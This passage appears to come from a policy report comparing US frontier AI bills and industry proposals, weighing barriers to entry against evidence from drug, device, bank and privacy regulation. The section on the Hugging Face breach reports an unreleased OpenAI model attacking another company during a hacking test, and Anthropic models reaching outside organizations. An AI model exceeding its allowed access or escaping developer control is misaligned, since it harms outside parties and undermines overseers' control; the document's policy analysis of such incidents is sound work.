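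The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties about catastrophic risk on developers of any AI model, including models below the federal threshold. Its rule that emergency orders are the only route protects only frontier developers, so Commerce could still send a company below the threshold a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, with no deadline or hearing.

The tiers already protect entrants from most of the burden, so letting the Under Secretary move the compute threshold in both directions would add little to it. If the threshold fell to 10^25, a small company that crossed it would have to publish a report with each model and disclose incidents, but the expensive duties would still apply only at $1 billion in spending. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving reductions to Congress, since a lower threshold would expose more companies to fines and prison terms.

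### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), released in June, proposes a federal law covering companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year and, unlike the Under Secretary, could raise or lower them. Anthropic also suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

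Anthropic's proposed framework has a compute threshold a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it would affect fewer growing companies. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations that spends $400 million a year and earns $20 million would enter the FRONTIER Act's large tier after three years, with a yearly audit, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it. A company with $700 million in AI revenue and an efficient model at 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered by Anthropic's framework but not by the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet only one of its revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year and sold nothing would have the full set of duties.

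Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months and a document on the capabilities and risks of each major new model. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk report. Anthropic worries that companies will choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent system for rating and assigning evaluators.

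Anthropic lists several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. Another would require the agency to go to court first. These limits would protect developers against arbitrary orders, but under the first, an agency that knew of a danger its evaluators had missed would have to wait for a listed violation.

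Anthropic later began offering lawmakers a draft bill, which *Politico* reported and *Mother Jones* described. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The June framework had also listed automated AI research as a danger. *Mother Jones* objects that the government could not act on smaller disasters or on fraud. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use. *Mother Jones* describes the federal government as comparatively friendly to Anthropic, but Commerce took the company's models offline in June.

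### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give the government a stronger power, to block the release of models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters reported these terms in September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published any text or settled how much power the government would hold.

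Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test models, but nobody has reported whether developers would have to wait for the results before releasing. If they did, the rule would in effect be a license. A fixed time limit for objections would make the burden much smaller. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models have such capabilities, so the bill would at first apply to companies that could withstand a delay.

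Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could respond to the incident by ordering a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

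Lieu and Moran's bill would cover a system only if training it cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. No entrant would meet the revenue test with its first model. A leading developer's newest model might not meet it either, since it has no previous year of sales, unless regulators treat it as a new version of an older system. The most capable models could then be exempt in their first months, when people know least about them.

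### Whether the bills would have reached the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face two days before the two House bills appeared, which makes the breach a fair test of them. According to OpenAI, quoted in the same Broadband Breakfast article, it happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and nobody was hurt.

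| Proposal | Covers an unreleased model | Would have required a report | Could have stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, within 72 hours | Only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Probably not | Only for a listed violation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Unknown | Only if it threatened over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
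| Senate draft | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not, since the reported power concerns releases |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act does best because it counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. The bill's exclusion for deliberate tests applies only to a separate kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI might have argued that a model told to hack had stayed under control, but the argument would be weak once the model had attacked another company. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and a definition would settle the question. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a developer that doesn't notice an escape doesn't have to report it.

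Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, cited the breakout in a press release from Rep. Trahan's office as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". OpenAI had disclosed it without any such law, but the bill would have set a deadline and also required disclosure from less willing companies. The bill would probably not have prevented the attack. A safety framework must explain how a developer decides whether to use a model internally, and verifiers would examine internal use, but the bill sets no rule for isolating a model during a hacking test. The Under Secretary could add one to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

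An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The breach was a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the dangers the bill lists. But the Secretary would have had to find that continued use of the model threatened a disaster on the scale the bill defines. A model that had just broken into one company might well have been able to cause one, but officials would have had to make that case from the developer's own evidence.

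Anthropic's framework, like California's law, would require a report on loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The breach might have appeared in OpenAI's next six-monthly risk report, which must consider dangers from models used inside the company. Anthropic's own models gained access to three outside organizations that summer, and the company's proposal would probably not have required a prompt report of that either.

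The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu could argue that the test ended when the agent reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still not offering the model to others.

### The charge of a protected monopoly

*Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026), published in September on the conservative site Townhall, warns that regulation could cement the largest technology companies' dominance in AI. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had answered this kind of charge when they introduced the bill. Obernolte said it focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). His co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida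 Republican, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill covers only a handful of companies.

The answer holds for the bill's top tier, where compliance costs of $20 million would be at most 0.6% of a company's yearly development spending. It is weaker for the middle tier. At the earlier estimates of $3 million to $20 million a year, compliance would cost a company that had just become large 0.9% to 6% of its spending, or 18% to 120% of its average yearly revenue. Spending is the better comparison because such a company relies on investors' money, and a 6% cost would be a burden but hardly enough to create a monopoly.

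The deadlines give incumbents a smaller advantage. Companies that are already large when the law passes would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while a company that qualifies later would have 90 days. The shorter deadline is a barrier in Stigler's sense, although a company can anticipate reaching $1 billion in spending. A developer's framework would also have to describe how it incorporates widely accepted industry practices, which the leading companies have mostly written. Congress could fix the deadline problem by giving every company a year.

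The charge of raising barriers to entry fits some other proposals better. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. If the leading companies could keep selling their current models during the pause, nobody could build a better rival. The bill's supporters would accept that loss of competition because they believe the danger from advanced AI is far greater.

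### Federal rules and state laws

The industry makes an argument similar to the monopoly charge when it calls for federal preemption, the overriding of state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His point may hold for online age checks, one of his examples, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already exempt small businesses from their main duties.

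The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill would override less state law, but with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the clause targets three states' frontier laws.

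Once the federal duties began, California would lose little, because the bill's reporting deadline is shorter than the state's and California requires no audit. New York would lose more, including its financial regulator's power to write further rules. A bigger problem is that the override would take effect when the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. But it asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

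On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would let a state cover dangerous models below 10^26 operations, which would partly fix the problem created by the one-way threshold, but developers would face more variation between states. A court might also struggle to decide which law is more protective when a state has a lower threshold but a slower reporting deadline. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

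Anthropic's June framework falls between the two versions. It would allow an override only after Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and only for the functions that the law takes over.

### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Lieu's bill was with the Homeland Security Committee. He wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bill.

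*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed bill and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal law to include independently verified safety standards.

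The new majorities can bring a bill to a House vote without Republican help. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The Senate is harder, because most bills need 60 votes there to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which leaves Democrats about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports, and lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas a final law should contain. Republican votes may well depend on how far the bill overrides state laws,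 a provision Trahan has just weakened.

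## Proposals for company charters and an industry-run regulator

Most of the federal bills would leave a company free to build and sell AI until an official found something wrong. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 that would instead require companies to get permission to be in the business. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded body to test the most capable models.

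### A charter as the price of entry

*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, proposes that every AI company need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The proposal combines a system modeled on national bank charters with testing like that the government requires for nuclear materials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

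The senators' 2023 framework would have licensed developers of certain models, while Jayapal would license companies in general and then require a second permission for some of their products. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to show in isolated government facilities that it was safe and get federal approval. Each company would maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

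Many of the other conditions have little to do with catastrophe. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate as well as a safety specialist. Companies would have to bargain with unions and get permission and pay before using copyrighted works, and they could not use location, shopping and health data gathered by surveillance. A company that broke these terms could lose its charter, an outcome that Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls a corporate death penalty.

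Jayapal's office defends the proposal's breadth by arguing that lobbyists have stalled narrower bills one at a time. But each condition is also a possible reason to refuse or withdraw a charter, so a developer with an excellent safety record could lose its charter over a labor dispute. The copyright rule would burden newcomers more, because established companies have already trained models on material they did not pay for and can earn money from them while they negotiate.

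### A license aimed at the incumbents

Jayapal wants the charter to break up a market that critics expect licensing to protect. Under the proposal, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered AI companies couldn't take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that these restrictions would let "alternative responsible AI models" emerge.

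Google, which owns data centers, a search engine and the Gemini models, would have to split up. So would Amazon, which sells computing power alongside its own Nova models. Newcomers would no longer face one of the disadvantages of late entry described earlier, having to rent chips from a competitor.

The separation could hurt newcomers too. The framework would ban cross-equity stakes, and money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic grow from a startup into a rival of OpenAI. Developers also couldn't avoid renting from the cloud companies by building their own data centers, as xAI did to train Grok.

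The $1 billion threshold is a bigger problem for entrants. Safe Superintelligence would have needed the approval of Congress as soon as it raised $1 billion in 2024, before it had a product, because a company that sells shares for $1 billion is worth at least that much afterwards. Developing even one frontier model probably costs over $1 billion, so almost any company trying to reach the frontier would need a vote in Congress first. If approval required an ordinary law, it would need the president's signature and, in most cases, 60 votes in the Senate.

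Incumbents would face the same vote, but members of Congress would find it much harder to shut down a company whose products millions of voters and several federal agencies use than to reject an applicant they have never heard of.

*Broadband Breakfast* points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the separation would apply to particular corporate structures. If the term covers anyone who sells a product that uses AI, a ten-person firm building an app on Claude would need a charter, a chief safety officer and three reserved board seats. If it covers only companies that train large models, most of the industry would be exempt. The framework is not yet a bill, so Jayapal can still define the term.

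An opinion article on Common Dreams, prompted by Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, proposed a narrower license. Frontier developers would need a federal license, with insurance scaled to plausible harms, for any public offering. Listed companies such as Alphabet would need the same license for their frontier work. Without that last provision, a challenger would need a license to go public when its listed rivals had not needed one.

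### What happened to new banks

Both of the approvals that Jayapal proposes have precedents in American banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years and declined to renew it in 1811. It chartered a second in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832. Many state legislatures also voted on banks one by one, which encouraged favoritism and bribery. From the late 1830s, states such as New York began to let anyone who met published conditions open a bank, and Congress set up a national system on the same principle in 1863. The modern bank charter was thus partly a way to take these decisions away from legislators, and Jayapal's proposal would give legislators such decisions again for companies worth $1 billion or more.

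The tier for smaller companies is closer to today's bank charters, which have a better record on new entry. Founders opened more than 100 banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis, although every one of them needed a charter. From 2009 to 2013, they opened only seven in total. Bankers and many politicians blamed the regulations that followed the crisis.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested that explanation in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014). They modeled decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013 and estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. They attributed that share to low interest rates and weak demand for banking services. A bank earns the difference between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors. When rates are near zero, it charges borrowers less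 but can hardly pay depositors any less, so a new bank earns little.

That leaves at most 25% for regulation, which could still mean up to 25 missing banks each year, given a fall of about 100 a year. Bank failures got more attention, but Roisin McCord and Edward Simpson Prescott, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in 2014, found that the number of commercial banks had dropped by 14% since the crisis mainly because new entry had collapsed.

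One of the rules that changed was a barrier in Stigler's sense, because it held many new banks to higher capital requirements and closer supervision than established ones. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation lengthened the period the rule covered from three years to seven. The agency went back to three years in 2016.

Later events fit Adams and Gramlich's estimate badly. If low interest rates had been the main obstacle, bank openings should have recovered when rates rose. Short-term rates passed 5% in 2023, yet fewer than 20 new banks opened that year, far below the old figure of 100. Regulation may matter more than the estimate suggests, or something else may have changed permanently, such as competition from online lenders or the cost of banking software. The study can't distinguish these explanations because its data end in 2013.

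The banking evidence shows that many firms can still enter an industry that requires charters, and that entry depends on what a newcomer expects to earn after meeting the conditions. But the comparison understates how much Jayapal's plan would discourage entry. A bank's founders need perhaps tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the price of one frontier training run, so they risk much less on an application. A bank charter also gives access to insured deposits, a cheap source of money, while an AI charter would only lift a prohibition. And bank charters don't expire, so a bank's investors don't have to plan for a renewal vote.

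### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokerages. In *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, 张 explains that member fees pay for it and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews its rule changes. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body for AI, overseen by the federal government and paid for mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

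Hassabis's proposed body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, so the body would in effect be licensing releases. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

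Models below the frontier would be exempt. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* observes that this avoids the charge of regulatory capture. That holds only until a smaller company builds a model good enough to compete with the leaders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

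The burden on newcomers would depend heavily on the fees, which Hassabis doesn't specify. If the body cost $500 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $50 million. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure at its late 2026 pace, but 15% of the budget of a company that spends $333 million. If the fees rose with revenue instead, a newcomer would pay almost nothing. The tests could also favor incumbents. Hassabis would have the body write them in consultation with the leading developers until it could build its own, so in the early years incumbents would help write tests that later entrants had to pass.

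Benchmarks would catch an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But the review takes place before release, so it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Hassabis also expects developers to fix serious flaws after release, which they can't do for an open-weight model.

### Who wanted it, and who didn't

Hassabis's competitors widely praised the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman. Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. David Sacks preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already helping to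 develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. After the June letter to Anthropic, the proposal appealed to companies partly because it offered a process they could predict.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed and told President Trump so in a private call in the week of 17 August, according to a *Politico* story summarized in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. In an essay that month, he argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would add significant risk to America's lead over China. A 30-day review would cause a delay of about that length unless it ran alongside the company's own tests.

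Zuckerberg's objection concerns speed and doesn't mention new competitors, but it shows that the largest companies don't all see a regulator as protection. He reportedly also urged Trump to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch views, an example of how an incumbent can try to shape a regulator it failed to prevent.

Sacks moved away from the idea too. By late August he was promoting voluntary labels like the film industry's age ratings, and he compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would wait in line. In September the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with leading companies. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. As far as the public record shows, nobody had set up a FINRA-style body by early December.

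### Why FINRA works only beneath a public regulator

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Hassabis has copied FINRA without the rest of the regulatory system it belongs to. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has passed over almost a century, and the SEC supervises its work. Federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. AI has no equivalent body of federal law, so an industry body could enforce only standards that it or its members had written. A developer it barred from the market would have good grounds to challenge it in court.

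FINRA's record is mixed even with the SEC above it. Kahn reports that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG, a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Small brokerages can't afford to do this, so weak fines favor large firms and fail to protect the public. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which expects that a similar body for AI would be even weaker without a public agency behind it.

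FINRA also does a different job from the one Hassabis has in mind. It mostly supervises how brokers behave and rarely examines investments before they go on sale, as *Mint* notes. Its experience is therefore of little help in judging whether an industry body could decide within 30 days that a model is safe to release, but more useful in judging whether such a body would punish the companies that pay for it.

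Yoshua Bengio wants a clear schedule for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, with independent audits. Congress could go further and put the industry-run regulator under a public agency that enforces a statute. That would answer most of Ramzanali and Lenhart's objection and resemble the FRONTIER Act, under which a Commerce Department official licenses private verifiers.

### Whether slowing down would create a cartel

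Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown. Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* responded that he was proposing a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit competition. It argued that the leading companies lose money because each must keep spending on new models to avoid falling behind. If they all slowed together, according to the article, they could safely cut that spending, while regulation and coordination with China would keep challengers from overtaking them.

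The passages the magazine quotes from the essay partly support this, but less than the headline suggests. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would also bind companies that won't cooperate. He wanted outside evaluators stationed permanently inside the companies and rules to keep capabilities in balance with safety. He didn't propose to fix prices or divide up customers, and a rule for frontier companies wouldn't apply to a startup well behind them.

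Such a rule could help companies that are catching up. If the leaders held their largest runs at $1 billion for a year, a follower spending $400 million on its largest run could reach $960 million by the end of that year, at the usual growth of 2.4 times a year. But if the rule also stopped the follower at the leaders' level, it could match them but never pass them, and the leaders would keep the advantage of their existing customers. The magazine's charge therefore depends heavily on which of these rules Congress would write.

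The cost of evaluators could become a more ordinary barrier. *The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure but 60% of the $333 million company's yearly budget. If regulators treated contracts of that size as normal practice, few newcomers could afford them. The magazine also claims that evaluators Amodei favors have financial and family ties to Anthropic. Whether or not that is true, the claim is a reason for a public authority to assign evaluators, as Anthropic itself suggested in June.

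Bessent rejected the plan within days. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told a House committee that Congress should not exempt the companies from liability, and warned against "regulatory capture". Amodei's request was different. *FedScoop* quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", meaning a waiver of competition law so that rivals could talk. Liability for harm would not stop developers from agreeing with each other on how fast to compete.

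The cartel charge is strongest against the waiver, because American antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A waiver that covered only test results, security flaws and accidents would give the companies little to collude over. A waiver that let them discuss when to train or release their next models would cover the main thing they compete on. Amodei's plan to coordinate the pace of development would need a waiver close to this broader kind.

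## What approval rules and size cut-offs did in other industries

Most claims about who would gain from AI licensing are predictions, because the AI rules are too new to have measured effects on competition. Drug makers, device makers, app developers and listed companies have faced comparable rules for much longer, and economists have tried to measure what those rules cost them. As with bank charters, it is hard to separate a rule's effect from other changes at the time.

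### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a set time, the company could go ahead. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which also required companies to prove that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over trials on people. The amendments abolished the time limit, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

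The bill gained the support it needed because the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments.

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many drugs the 1962 law had prevented, Peltzman fitted a formula to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the volume of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

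Peltzman also estimated how much the proof-of-effectiveness rule saved patients by reducing spending on drugs that don't work, which he identified using the American Medical Association's evaluations. By a harsh reading of these, 8 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He valued the reduction in waste at $139 million for each year's new drugs, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing the bad ones. But he valued the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year and put the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

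Those figures leave out safety. Peltzman analyzed unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in a separate paper and concluded that including them made the net loss larger.

Five years later Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his formula couldn't explain. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better toxicology might have led companies to run more tests whatever the law required. These changes would have affected other countries too, so the three economists compared the United States with Britain, which began to review drugs for safety before sale in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971.

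The table converts their figures into research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars. They assumed that all drug research spending went into new chemicals, which overstates the cost of each drug but should not affect the trend.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The British cost then more than doubled in the period when Britain adopted its own proof-of-effectiveness rule.

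Grabowski and his co-authors assumed that without the amendments American research would have become less productive at the British rate, about 15% a year. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(new drugs per research dollar) = constant − 0.85 × L − time trend

L is 1 for the years after the amendments and 0 for the years before. Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave figures as low as 1.8. By this estimate, the amendments caused more than a third of the total rise in cost. The estimate rests on assumptions chosen so that any error would understate the law's effect. For instance, none of the British decline is counted as an effect of regulation, although British companies also developed drugs for the American market. The amendments therefore probably caused a large part of the fall in new drugs, though Peltzman's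 case that they caused all of it is weak.

Part of the burden was waiting for approval. The FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and about 27 months after 1967. Chorniy and Bailey studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005 and found one fewer drug in development, on average, in categories where review took three months longer. Part of that difference may come from difficult diseases, which could both lengthen reviews and discourage research.

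Officials can also speed up approvals when they want to. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that after Congress renewed the fee program for generic manufacturers in 2017 and made approval easier, more companies entered the generic drug market and prices fell.

### Small drug makers and first movers in devices

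An average effect can hide differences between large and small companies. Lacy Glenn Thomas, who co-wrote the British comparison, later used the same control to compare companies by research spending. His *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that FDA rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. The largest companies lost only a little productivity and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than the rules cost them.

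No result in this literature better supports critics of licensing. The law imposed the same duties on every company, so it created no barrier in Stigler's sense, but small companies could not bear them and large ones gained. Peltzman had found it hard to explain the amendments as a disguised cartel, since drug makers as a group seemed neither to gain nor to lose much. An overall result like that can hide large transfers from small companies to large ones.

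Thomas's estimate has the same weakness as the earlier one, because it assumes that British and American research would have followed the same path under the same rules. It also doesn't show that officials favored large companies. Even a neutral official who can wait for more evidence will tend to decide sooner on companies with familiar records, and large, old companies have longer records.

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval waits for the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device with those for the companies that followed. Her sample covered 847 approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Earlier research on drugs had found the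 opposite, an advantage for the first company.

Stern put the cost of that delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Reviews took longer when companies and officials hadn't settled what an application should contain or how to evaluate it, and technical novelty had little to do with the delay. An earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* estimates that approval times for later applicants fell by about 40% once the FDA published formal guidance for a type of device. It also finds that the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

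Inventing a new type of device takes money, so poorer companies might be rare among pioneers even without a long review. Stern's sample includes only devices that the FDA approved, so it would miss a company that ran out of money while waiting. Her estimate of the cost of delay does not subtract the value of finding any defects during the extra months of review.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023), a Cato Institute summary of the research, covers safety better. It compares established types of device for which the FDA eased its requirements at various times with types it left alone. Where the FDA eased the requirements, companies produced more and better new devices, more companies entered and the price of the medical procedures fell. Small companies and those with little regulatory experience improved most. If the same held for all 2,500 or so types of medium-risk device, the rules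 could be costing up to $55 billion a year in lost benefits, according to the summary. That is nearly a third of the value of all the devices Americans buy each year.

The summary also reports that lighter regulation can make products safer, possibly because federal approval shields makers of the highest-risk devices from many state lawsuits, and a company whose device no longer has that approval is easier to sue. But the FDA presumably chose to deregulate types of device that it already considered safe. The result shows that officials can relax rules for familiar products without harm, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if they never examined new ones.

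### A privacy law for almost every company

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including companies far smaller than frontier AI developers. Companies must, for example, ask people's permission before using their data for targeted advertising, and let them see, correct and erase it. The GDPR has no approval step.

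In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to make them predicts that, in the long run, the law reduces both app use and the benefit to users by about a third.

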